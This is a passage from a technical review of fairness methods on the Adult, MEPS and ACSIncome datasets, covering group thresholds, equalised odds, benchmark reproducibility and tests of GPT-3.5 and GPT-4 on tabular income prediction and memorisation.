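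Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity and equalised odds on other grounds. They argue that when a model predicts poorly for one group, the decision maker should bear the loss, because it can pay for better data and the group cannot. They estimated how much profit a lender would lose, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and assuming that lending is profitable only to people with at most an 18% chance of defaulting. The lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for all races, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalised odds and 69.8% with demographic parity.

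That defence works better for equal opportunity than for parity. In the example, no man loses a favourable prediction under equal opportunity, but 60 men with high incomes lose one under parity.

### Why equalised odds can require a lottery

Each threshold gives a group one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Under the equal opportunity rule above, the model identifies 58% of high earners of both sexes, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the men and 6% of the women who are not high earners. Lowering the women's threshold enough to raise their false positive rate to 10% would also raise their true positive rate above 58%, so no single threshold for women matches both of the men's rates.

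Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving a group two thresholds. People who score above the upper threshold always get a favourable prediction, those below the lower threshold never do, and those in between get one with a fixed probability. In the example, the rule flags about 58 of the 80 women who score 0.4 and about 38 of the 860 who score 0.05. It correctly flags no more high-earning women than equal opportunity does, and it wrongly flags 33 more women.

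A slightly more accurate solution (83.8% accuracy) raises the men's threshold to 0.65 and uses a lottery to bring women to the same error rates. It identifies only 38% of high earners in each sex. Equalised odds can therefore make a model worse for everyone, because every group's error rates must be ones the model can achieve for the group it predicts least well. Allowing a small gap between the groups' error rates often avoids the lottery.

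### Income predictions by race

Ding and colleagues tested threshold adjustment on ACSIncome, the newer income task, aiming for demographic parity between white and Black people. They compared it with learned fair representations, using a gradient-boosted model for both. They also repeated the test with a separate model and separate adjustments for each state, then combined the results.

| | National accuracy | National parity gap | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state parity gap |
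|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Changing the decision thresholds removed nearly the whole gap and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Learned fair representations lowered accuracy by 3 points but removed only about one point of the gap.

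Working state by state gave better accuracy because the starting models were better. The thresholds still reduced accuracy by 2.6 points, almost the same as nationally. The loss varied from less than one point in some states to about five in others. The small negative gap means that the combined decisions slightly favoured Black people. Parity within each state does not guarantee national parity, because the two groups are spread differently across the states.

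### Why other methods may not do better

Ding and colleagues conjecture that, on all of their datasets, no method for achieving demographic parity or equal error rates would beat adjusting the decision thresholds of the best unconstrained model. They believe well-tuned ensembles of decision trees already come close to the lowest possible error on these tasks.

The conjecture rests on a theorem by Hardt and colleagues. The theorem assumes that each score equals the true probability of the favourable label, given everything recorded about the person, including their group. Any other classifier that meets the fairness goal can then be modified by giving each person the decision it makes for a randomly chosen person with the same group and score.

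The new decisions depend only on score and group, but each group keeps the same selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, because people in the same group with the same score have the same chance of the favourable label, whatever their other features. Accuracy is also unchanged, so a rule that uses only score and group can match the rival's results.

Real scores are only approximately right. For equalised odds and equal opportunity, the theorem's second part limits the damage:

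extra loss ≤ 2√2 × d

Here d measures the error in the scores. It is the largest difference, across all thresholds, groups and true labels, between the share of people whose model score is above the threshold and the share whose true probability is. If d is 0.01, the limit is 0.028, or 2.8 points of accuracy. That is more than the accuracy lost to parity in the whole national experiment, so the theorem does not rule out a much better method.

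*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) describes cases where adjusting a trained model fails badly. In one, a person's group matches the label 95% of the time and a single other feature matches it 90% of the time. A model trained only to make the fewest yes/no errors uses the group and ignores the feature. Because its output depends only on the group, an adjustment can equalise error rates only by treating everyone alike, which is right half the time. A classifier that used only the feature would satisfy equalised odds and be right 90% of the time.

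A model that gave a probability based on both inputs would avoid this failure. But the same researchers found similar failures in models that produce scores and are limited to a few inputs. Changing thresholds is therefore safer for a flexible model with good probability estimates than for a very simple one.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the theory to partial fairness and many other goals. It proves that the best possible trade-offs can always be achieved by applying a threshold to each group, whichever kind of mitigation method is used. For some goals, the best rule selects the people in one group who score *below* a threshold. This can happen when a favourable decision harms people without the favourable label, as an unnecessary medical treatment does. The proof covers one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds.

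### A test with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the conjecture for equalised odds. They argue that earlier comparisons put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage because new methods often started from a better model, and because those methods left a small gap between groups while threshold adjustment had to remove it completely.

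To correct the first problem, the researchers "unprocessed" every model, including those trained with a fairness method. They kept each model's scores and chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the scores are. To correct the second, they wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap.

They combined four ordinary kinds of model with five mitigation methods, which gave 20 types including the unmitigated models. The methods were a tool that removes correlations with the protected attribute, learned fair representations, two versions of the reductions approach, and a fairness-constrained form of gradient boosting. They trained 50 models of each type, with different settings, in each of 11 tests. Five tests used tasks from the American Community Survey with four racial groups, five used the same tasks with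 only white and Black people, and one used MEPS.

In every test, the researchers picked the model with the highest validation accuracy before any threshold adjustment, then adjusted only that model's thresholds. At every permitted gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models on the test data, within the 95% confidence intervals. Adjusting thresholds was also much quicker, since one version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

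Fairness methods can still be useful despite this result. In three of the five main tests, the best scores came from a gradient-boosted model trained with one of them. The method produced slightly more accurate scores, and adjusting the thresholds then equalised the errors.

The MEPS result is weaker evidence than the others. Cruz and Hardt trained on panels 19 and 20, tested on panel 21, and compared three groups: Hispanic people, non-Hispanic white people and everyone else. The confidence intervals were the widest in the study, so a modest advantage for a competing method could have been missed. Cruz and Hardt also warn that scores learned from a smaller dataset may be further from the true probabilities. They did not use the Adult dataset or test the prejudice remover, adversarial training or representation neutralisation.

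### Using group membership at decision time

Researchers using Adult or MEPS can look up each person's sex or race before applying a threshold, but lenders often cannot. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as collecting the information to monitor compliance, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, guidance from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator.

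To work around the missing information, *CAFP* (2026) proposes querying a trained model twice for each person, apparently once with each value of the protected attribute, and averaging the results. This removes the direct effect of a sex column but not the effect of proxies such as "Husband".

Even when a person's group is known, the law may forbid using it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars US employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores job applicants could well count as such a test. In lending, Regulation B bars creditors from considering a prohibited basis, such as race or sex, in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. This rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) and in the current text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

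One response is to use sex or race during training but not when making decisions, as the prejudice remover can. Lipton and colleagues argue that this creates new unfairness, because the model has to infer people's groups from other features. In their synthetic hiring data, past employers had considered only experience, men had more of it on average, and women had longer hair. A group-blind fairness method nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring applicants with long hair, but it rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short.

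On Adult, the same group-blind method did not help. The parity ratio between women and men was 0.29, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary classifier. Separate thresholds raised the ratio to 0.53, still well below 0.8, with the same accuracy of 0.85.

A model can also apply separate thresholds without being given anyone's group. Wilms and Heitz examined such a model on Adult, with no sex column. When they chose a version with a parity gap of 0.05, its decisions followed a lower threshold for women and a higher one for men, though less sharply than with explicit thresholds. They ask whether the law should treat such a model differently from explicit thresholds if both produce much the same decisions.

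The current wording of Regulation B makes that question more pressing for lenders. It allows neutral criteria that have unequal effects, but not proxies designed or applied to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that deliberately trained a model to favour women through proxies might therefore break the rule even without recording applicants' sex.

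## Comparing results across the fairness literature

Published results for the same mitigation method on the same dataset can differ widely. In one study on Adult, adversarial training hardly changed the odds gap between the sexes, while in another it cut the parity gap by two thirds. Researchers' many small choices about data, measures and settings can affect results as much as the method they are testing.

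### How widely researchers use the two datasets

The earliest known fairness paper on Adult is *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), by Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy. Zemel and colleagues used Adult in 2013 to test learned fair representations. From 2018, IBM's toolkit made both Adult and MEPS easy to load.

Fabris and colleagues counted dataset uses in 558 fairness articles from conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Adult came first with 118, followed by COMPAS (records on criminal defendants in Florida) with 81. MEPS was not in the top nine, and the tenth dataset had seven uses, so MEPS had at most seven.

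MEPS is more common in software engineering, where researchers treat unfairness as a kind of bug. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviews 95 such studies, of which 48 use Adult and 17 use MEPS. MEPS is probably more common in this field partly because IBM's toolkit includes it. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for example, takes all five of its datasets from the toolkit, including Adult and MEPS.

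Fairness researchers still use Adult alongside newer datasets. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, checked fairness papers from two 2023 conferences and counted 13 uses of Adult and 10 of Folktables, the package that includes ACSIncome.

### What researchers use them for

Most studies predict the yes/no label. *FairRF* does this on both datasets and searches for random forests that combine high accuracy with a small parity gap. It varies the forest's settings and flips the recorded sex or race of some people in the training data.

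Other studies ask different questions of the same records:

- **Regression.** Some researchers predict the number of medical visits in MEPS instead of the yes/no label. A model can also give a prediction interval, such as 2 to 14 visits. Fairness then means that the intervals contain the true number equally often for each group.
- **Transfer.** Cruz and Hardt trained models on two MEPS panels and tested them on a later one.
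- **Robustness.** Rivas and Frank attacked Adult models with small changes to the inputs.
- **Explanation.** *Story MEPS* uses a model of health spending to demonstrate tools for explaining predictions.

Privacy studies often use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model or dataset reveals little about any one person. Under the basic definition, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is called the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

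Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, trained models on Adult with several privacy budgets and compared racial groups. The parity gap was smallest at budgets of 5 and 10. Naidu also proposes dividing each group's selection rate by its overfitting gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy), because overfitting can reveal who was in the training data. By that measure, the groups were most equal without privacy protection.

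The new measure divides a group's selection rate by the overfitting gap, which is so small that slight changes in it can greatly change the result. If the selection rate is 0.20, a gap of 0.004 gives a ratio of 50, and a gap of 0.002 gives 100. Naidu sets a minimum for the divisor and warns that this minimum determines the results when privacy is very strong.

Synthetic data can be used to protect privacy or to improve fairness. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) generated artificial records with differential privacy, trained models on them and tested the models on real people's data. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) compares methods on Adult, including FairTabGAN, which generates artificial records intended to be fairer than the originals.

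### Why two "Adult" results may not be comparable

Studies that name the same dataset often use different versions of it:

| | Rows | Inputs | Training share | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FairRF* | 45,222 | 99, after encoding | 50%, plus 20% for validation | 20 |
| Rivas and Frank | 45,222 | 102, after encoding | 60%, plus 20% for validation | 3 |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 47,621 | 10, before encoding | 60%, plus 20% for calibration | 20 |

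The total of 47,621 is the sum of the whole training file (32,561 rows) and the complete rows of the test file (15,060), so incomplete rows were probably removed only from the test file. The full dataset has 48,842 rows, of which 45,222 are complete. The effect on the results is likely to be small, but nobody could reproduce this version of the dataset from its name alone.

Some studies keep nearly all of the Adult data. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026), for example, lists about 48,000 rows and 14 features, which suggests that the survey weight is among the inputs. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* uses a copy of Adult from an earlier paper, so readers have to consult that paper to learn how the data were prepared.

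Even with identical data, two studies may compare different racial groups or use different decision thresholds. They may also give one name to different measures. The random forest that Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained on Adult had a gap between the sexes of 0.060 in true positive rates and 0.078 in false positive rates. Researchers have at least four ways to turn such a pair into a figure for equalised odds:

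| Calculation | Result for this forest |
|---|---|
| True positive gap only | 0.060 |
| Average of the two gaps | 0.069 |
| Larger of the two gaps | 0.078 |
| Sum of the two gaps | 0.138 |

IBM's toolkit reports the average of the two gaps, Du and colleagues report the sum, and Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, reports the larger gap. The appendix by Simson and colleagues gives a formula for "equalized odds difference" that uses only true positive rates, which makes it the same as the equal opportunity difference. The first and last rows of the table describe the same model, but a reader who compared them could conclude that one model was more than twice as unfair as another.

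### How often papers leave these choices out

Simson and colleagues examined 142 articles on fair classification with tabular data. Many articles used several datasets, which gave 280 combinations of article and dataset to check. For each one, Simson or a research assistant looked for details of the data in the article, its supplementary material and any published code.

Of the 280 experiments, 262 involved an ordinary prediction task. The researchers could not work out what was being predicted in 41 of these, or which protected attributes were used in 23. The input features were unclear in 132, though someone familiar with the dataset could make a reasonable guess in 34 of those. Analysis code was available for only 108 of the 280 experiments.

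A clear description can still be wrong. Ten of the 22 articles that used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, reported taking each customer's sex from a column that does not reliably contain it. Because the articles reported this choice, readers can find the mistake.

To see whether undocumented choices affect conclusions, the researchers used Bank Marketing, a dataset of a Portuguese bank's phone calls to sell term deposits. Nine articles had prepared it in seven ways. The articles used two versions of the file, took age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and divided ages at different points.

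The researchers trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven versions, averaged the results over ten random splits and ranked the models. They then compared the rankings between versions using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.75 for predictive performance and 0.04 for equalised odds. One model ranked second for fairness in one version and second from last in another.

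The figure of 0.04 probably overstates how much preparation alone matters. Some versions compare age groups and others compare groups by job or marital status, so there is no reason to expect the same model to be fairest in every case. The equalised odds gaps of the fairest and least fair models also differed by only about 0.10 on average, so chance could reorder many of the models. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable. The researchers attribute this to selection rates using everyone in the test set, while true positive rates use only people with the favourable label.

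The study did not repeat this experiment on Adult. Adult is larger than Bank Marketing, but researchers who use it also choose among sex, race and age, and they divide race and age in different ways, so similar reversals are plausible.

### Running every defensible analysis

Two of the same researchers had already tried a more systematic approach called multiverse analysis, in which a researcher lists the reasonable options at every step and runs all the combinations. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied it to the task of predicting, from American Community Survey data, whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance.

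They varied nine choices:

- which protected attributes to leave out of the inputs
- which racial groups to drop from the training data
- whether to scale the numerical columns
- how to group ages
- how to group incomes
- how to encode categories
- which of four kinds of model to train
- whether to balance the training and test sets by label, race or both
- where to set the decision threshold

Across the 61,440 models, equalised odds differences ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range. Better predictive performance was only weakly associated with larger gaps, so a researcher could often find a fairer model without losing performance. The choice of data split accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the threshold accounted for another 31.3%. Many papers mention these choices briefly or not at all.

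The researchers then evaluated the same predictions from each model in 28 ways. They either kept the racial groups separate or compared white people with everyone else, sometimes left out small groups, and sometimes tested only part of the population, such as US citizens or residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. The researchers use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing an evaluation because it gives a flattering result.

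Very small groups probably explain much of this spread. The standard evaluation reported the largest gap between any two of nine racial categories, although the two smallest categories together contained only 0.33% of the people. If a group has two people with the favourable label in the test set, its true positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one or two people can produce a gap near 1. This may also be why the split mattered so much.

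The usual comparisons on Adult and MEPS involve two large groups, so their results should vary much less than results for small groups. A paper can also report results separately for each racial group within the non-white category, so that combining them doesn't hide their differences, and include margins of error to show which gaps are too uncertain to interpret.

### Benchmarks that hold the choices fixed

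A benchmark study runs many methods on the same prepared data with the same measures. In an early example, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019), Sorelle Friedler and colleagues found that results were sensitive to how the data were split into training and test sets. When Simson and colleagues ran that study's algorithms on the different versions of Bank Marketing, the rankings were again unstable.

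#### Seventeen methods on five datasets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 methods, counting variants of the same method separately. Their eight tasks were Adult by sex, Adult by race, panel 19 of MEPS by race, and five from three other datasets. For each task, they trained seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and repeated every experiment on 50 random splits. One method did not support two of the datasets, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. Adult accounts for 238 of these and MEPS for 112.

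On average across 11 performance measures, the mitigation methods significantly reduced predictive performance in 53% of cases. They significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, but worsened both fairness and performance in 25%. Even the most successful method gave the best trade-off between fairness and performance in only 30% of cases.

These percentages show that a good result for one model and one measure is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. They combine all the tasks, so they don't measure how often methods succeed on Adult or MEPS alone.

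#### A baseline that overwrites predictions at random

The study also tested whether each method did better than deliberately damaging the model. It used Fairea, a procedure that replaces a randomly chosen share of a model's predictions with the more common label, which is lower income on Adult and lower healthcare use on MEPS.

If a share r of the predictions becomes "no", every group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate is multiplied by 1 − r. All differences between the groups shrink by the same proportion, although the parity ratio does not change. Accuracy moves towards that of flagging nobody:

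accuracy after overwriting = (1 − r) × original accuracy + r × accuracy of flagging nobody

A mitigation method should lose less accuracy than this for the same reduction in the gap. The formula can be applied to published MEPS results, assuming that 82.8% of people are low users, as in panel 19:

| | Gap before and after | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy from overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
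| Du and colleagues, summed odds gap | 0.210 to 0.099 | 0.862 to 0.839 | 0.844 |
| Sharma and colleagues, true positive gap | 0.104 to 0.035 | 0.848 to 0.838 | 0.835 |

By these measures, representation neutralisation did slightly worse than overwriting a random 53% of the original network's predictions with "no", and the boundary-distance penalty of Sharma and colleagues did slightly better. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

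Reweighing looks far better on this test. On MEPS, it removed more than 90% of the average odds difference in the toolkit's logistic regression and left balanced accuracy at 0.754. Overwriting enough predictions to match that reduction would leave balanced accuracy at about 0.52, barely above the 0.5 that comes from flagging nobody. The test is harder for overwriting with balanced accuracy than it would be with plain accuracy.

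#### Benchmarks from 2026

*FairRF* compares its own method with five established ones on Adult, MEPS and three other datasets, across 20 splits. Reweighing with logistic regression gave the best combinations of performance and demographic parity. Equalised odds post-processing of a random forest was best for average odds, and no method clearly won for equal opportunity. These results combine all the datasets.

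The paper also tests whether random forests were the right model for its search. Random forests gave the best set of trade-offs on Adult by race, but logistic regression did better on Adult by sex and on MEPS.

Some details in the paper need checking against its published code. One passage says the search chooses models using validation data, but another refers to the test data. Choosing models on test data would give the method an unfair advantage. The paper also describes MEPS as data from 2019 on whether "furniture is utilised". The dataset's 15,830 rows match panel 19, which the toolkit takes from 2015, so the paper may have confused the panel number with the year.

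Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight fairness methods on models trained with private synthetic data at 12 privacy budgets. Reject-option classification and equalised odds post-processing gave the best trade-offs overall. Reweighing reliably reduced parity gaps but often lowered performance. The reductions approach preserved performance but narrowed the gaps less.

Post-processing had an advantage in the main experiment because the researchers tuned it on real records, while the models learned from synthetic ones. They therefore ran another test in which the tuning data were also private.

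*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reduces the influence of any single dataset in two other ways. It uses 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states, and it adds 12 tasks from other sources. However, the 120 tasks share a questionnaire and many of the same respondents, so they provide much less independent evidence than 120 separate datasets would.

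*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) chose its 21 datasets by fixed rules before running any fairness method. This prevents researchers from dropping datasets on which their method does badly. The benchmark keeps only numerical columns, a rule that would remove more than half of Adult's features.

### Where the rankings disagree

Cruz and Hardt found that adjusting the thresholds of one good model matched or beat every other method they tested for equalised odds. In *FairRF*, equalised odds post-processing ranked first only for average odds, partly because it was not designed for demographic parity, where reweighing ranked first.

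The two studies also used different versions of post-processing. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe it, the toolkit's version changes yes/no predictions with certain probabilities. It therefore cannot distinguish someone who scored 0.51 from someone who scored 0.99. Cruz and Hardt set thresholds on the scores themselves, so a poor result for the toolkit's version is not evidence against adjusting thresholds in general.

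Results for learned fair representations differed even more. In the ACSIncome experiment by Ding and colleagues, the method barely narrowed the parity gap between white and Black people. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that it often brought parity gaps close to zero but substantially reduced performance. Their ACSIncome task covered only Utah, compared men with women and used a lower cut-off for income. These differences could explain the disagreement, as could different settings of the method's three weights.

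In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, the reductions approach removed most of the gaps on Adult, but on private synthetic data it narrowed them only to a limited extent. Sharma and colleagues started from an unusually large gap. Readers need to know both the size of the reduction and the gap that remains to compare such results.

### Splits, seeds and tuning

A random seed fixes the random choices in a program. If researchers change the seed but keep the same split between training and test data, the spread of results does not include variation between test sets. Du and colleagues varied the seed across their five runs on Adult, so the spread of their results may understate the uncertainty.

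The true positive gap by sex in Rivas and Frank's Adult models had a standard deviation of almost 0.05 between splits. If repeats were independent, the standard error of the average would be that figure divided by the square root of the number of repeats:

| Splits | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

Repeated splits reuse the same people, so the true uncertainty is larger than the spread of results across splits. Fifty splits of Adult cannot provide as much evidence as 50 new surveys, and significance tests that treat the splits as independent will produce too many false positives.

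Comparing methods on the same splits helps, because a split that produces a large gap for one method will often do so for every method. Researchers can calculate the difference between two methods on each split and average the differences. *FairRF* compares methods on the same splits and uses a statistical test for paired results.

Tuning can also decide a comparison, since a new method with carefully chosen settings will often beat an old one with default settings. The FFB benchmark, by Han and co-authors, reduces this problem for in-processing methods by giving them a common framework. Shkabrii and colleagues followed FFB in their Adult experiments, training every fairness method with the ordinary loss for the first 50 steps and then searching over all of that method's own settings.

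A full search can still favour methods with more settings to try, because they get more attempts. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* therefore tries eight settings for most of its methods at each strength of fairness penalty. Those methods get the same number of attempts but different amounts of computing time, because some take longer to train.

### What a paper needs to report

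Simson and colleagues ask researchers to state the dataset version, the processing, the prediction target, the features and the protected attributes, and to publish their code. For a result on Adult or MEPS to be checked, a paper should report:

- **Source and rows:** the file used, the number of rows before and after each deletion and, for MEPS, the panel and year.
- **Inputs:** every column given to the model, including whether sex, race or the survey weight is among them, and how the researcher encoded them.
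- **Survey weights:** whether training and evaluation used them.
- **Groups and label:** how the researcher defined each group, which outcome counts as favourable, and how many people in each group have that outcome in the test set.
- **Splits:** the share of rows in each part, any balancing by group or label, the number of repeats and the seeds. For MEPS, this includes whether members of the same household could be in both training and test data.
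- **Threshold:** the rule for choosing it, applied in the same way to the baseline and the mitigated model.
- **Counts for each group:** true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, before and after mitigation. Readers can calculate all the usual measures of yes/no decisions from these, whatever names the paper uses.
- **Formulas:** the exact definition of each fairness measure, including whether it averages, adds or takes the larger of two gaps, and what happens to the signs.
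- **Simple comparisons:** the performance of flagging nobody, of overwriting predictions at random and of adjusting the baseline's thresholds.
- **Tuning:** the settings tried for each method, the rule for choosing between them and the rows used to make the choice.
- **Uncertainty:** the spread across splits, and the average difference between methods on the same splits with its margin of error.
- **Code:** everything needed to get from the original file to the published tables.

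## Testing language models and pretrained tabular models on the same data

Every model described so far learned to predict income or healthcare use from the rows of a dataset. A language model such as GPT-4 has already learned from a huge amount of text, so a researcher can describe a person in words and ask for a prediction without further training. Gaps between groups in the model's predictions can come from that text as well as from the dataset.

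### From a table row to a prompt

A prompt for an invented woman in Adult might read:

> Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? Reply "yes" or "no". Age: 46. Workclass: Private. Education: Bachelors. Marital status: Divorced. Occupation: Tech-support. Relationship: Unmarried. Sex: Female. Capital gain: 0. Capital loss: 0. Hours per week: 38.

The prompt format varies between studies. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad set of safety tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, put all 14 features, including the survey weight, into one long sentence about "a person in 1996". The prompt above gives no year, so a model might base its prediction for the woman on present-day wages, although far fewer people earned $50,000 in 1994.

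Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, used the written answers of closed models, but for open models they compared the probabilities of the possible answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "no" 0.28, a researcher can use 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28), or 0.30, as the person's score. The researcher can then change the threshold for predicting "yes" and check whether the gap between groups changes, which a written "yes" or "no" does not allow. The folktexts package, presented in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), extracts such scores for ACSIncome and plots calibration for each group.

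Language models can use the training data in three ways:

- **Without examples (zero-shot):** the prompt contains only the task and the person's details.
- **With examples (few-shot, or in-context learning):** the prompt also includes some labelled people, typically 16 to 50. The model's parameters do not change.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researcher continues the model's training on labelled rows, which does change its parameters.

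A prompt usually describes one person, but demographic parity compares selection rates across groups. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) points out that prompting for one person at a time cannot express a group criterion. One of the four methods that Cherepanova and colleagues tested avoids this limit by giving the model a batch of people. The model makes its predictions, checks the selection rates, and changes its answers for people it considers borderline.

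### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* used samples of 200 people from Adult and controlled how far the base rates of men and women differed. In a sample with equal base rates, an error-free model would have no parity gap. Without examples in the prompt, the gap between men and women was 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for GPT-4. The gap between white and Black people was 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and 0.16 for GPT-4. Because the samples are small, the margin of error for the gap by sex is up to about ±0.14.

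Adding 32 examples in which the same share of men and women had high incomes reduced the gaps by sex to 0.03 and 0.10. The gaps were 0.12 and 0.28 when all the men in the examples had high incomes and none of the women did.

The paper's most striking figure is a parity gap of 0.71 for GPT-4, with an accuracy of 85.5%. The table gives the difference in base rates as 0.5, but the numbers fit a fully skewed sample, in which every man and no woman has a high income. If such a sample has equal numbers of men and women, the parity gap equals 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.71 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's figures in the same table (73.0% and 0.46) also fit this formula, and the paper reports them elsewhere for the fully skewed sample. A perfect model would have a gap of 1 on that sample, so 0.71 mainly reflects accuracy. GPT-4's figures with 16 balanced examples (78.0% and 0.38) do not fit the formula, so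 the apparent improvement may partly come from a change of test set.

In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with a random forest and a small neural network. They kept ten of Adult's features, including sex and relationship, and ran each experiment five times. The gaps below are absolute values.

| GPT-3.5 on Adult | Parity gap | True positive gap | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
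|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.898 | 0.742 |
| 50 examples | 0.257 | 0.271 | 0.899 | 0.781 |
| 50 examples, labels flipped | 0.148 | 0.037 | 0.682 | 0.614 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.190 | 0.071 | 0.915 | 0.799 |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.696 |

Without examples, GPT-3.5 classified 46% of men and 6.5% of women as high earners, compared with true rates of 30% and 11%. It correctly identified 84% of the high-earning men and 36% of the high-earning women. Marriage may explain some of this difference, because far more of the men in Adult are married. But removing just the sex column reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.483 to 0.273, so the word "Female" itself also affected the model's predictions.

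Flipping the labels in the examples, so that high earners were shown as low earners and the reverse, nearly closed the gap in true positive rates between women and men. Liu, Gautam and colleagues take this as further evidence that the bias was already in the model. However, the model was now less accurate than if it had labelled everyone a low earner, which suggests that the gap narrowed because it labelled too many people as high earners. It found about 80% of high-earning women and 76% of high-earning men, but the published rates imply that it also wrongly labelled about a third of the other women and 45% of the other men as high earners.

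Fine-tuning on the whole training set worked much better. The gap in true positive rates was 0.071, smaller than the neural network's 0.123. Adding extra copies of minority-group records to the training data widened the gap again, to about 0.23.

Cherepanova and colleagues tried less drastic ways to change the predictions. Besides the batch method, they had a language model rewrite a fairness instruction 100 times, using the selection rates from earlier attempts as feedback. They also trained a "soft prompt" of 50 adjustable vectors with a penalty for unequal scores, and chose examples of the same sex as the person being classified. They report better demographic parity with little loss of performance. However, they selected the best instructions using parity measured on the test set, which favours their method.

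### Whether the models have memorised Adult

Adult has been public since 1996, so a language model may have seen the test rows and their labels during training. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, checked for this with four tests:

- **Header test:** the model sees the first rows of the file and has to continue it word for word.
- **Row completion:** it sees consecutive rows from a random place and has to produce the next one.
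- **Feature completion:** it sees a random row with one highly distinctive value missing and has to supply it.
- **First token:** it sees consecutive rows and has to produce only the beginning of the next.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue the beginning of the Adult file (the header test) but failed the other three memorisation tests. Four of five open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, also passed the header test on Adult and failed row completion. The first rows of popular datasets often appear in published notebooks, which probably explains why the models did better on the header test. Neither GPT model showed signs of having memorised ACSIncome data from 2022. Passing a test is strong evidence of memorisation, but a model that fails may still have memorised rows that the prompt does not bring out.

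To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers gave 20 examples to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented the same people in four formats. They first used the original values, then slightly changed some digits, then renamed the columns and categories, and finally replaced all names and values with anonymous codes and standardised numbers.

| Accuracy | Adult, GPT-3.5 | Adult, GPT-4 | ACSIncome, both models |
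|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Digits changed | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Renamed | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Anonymous | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.59 |

Renaming lowered accuracy by two or three points on Adult, compared with at most one on ACSIncome. Memorisation seems to matter much less here than on the Titanic passenger list, where changing digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.82. Accuracy drops sharply in the last row on both income datasets, so the models rely heavily on the meaning of features such as "education" and "occupation". GPT-4's best accuracy was well below that of logistic regression (0.86) and only about five points above that of flagging nobody.

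Bordt and colleagues did not measure fairness, but memorisation would probably make error rates look more equal between the sexes than they would be for new people. A model that recalled every label would identify all the high earners of both sexes, so its true positive gap would be zero and its parity gap would equal the 0.195 gap in the labels. Recalling a tenth of the labels in each group would shrink the true positive gap by about a tenth. Testing the same model on renamed columns and on a recent year of ACSIncome is a reasonable check.

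### Language models against established methods in 2026

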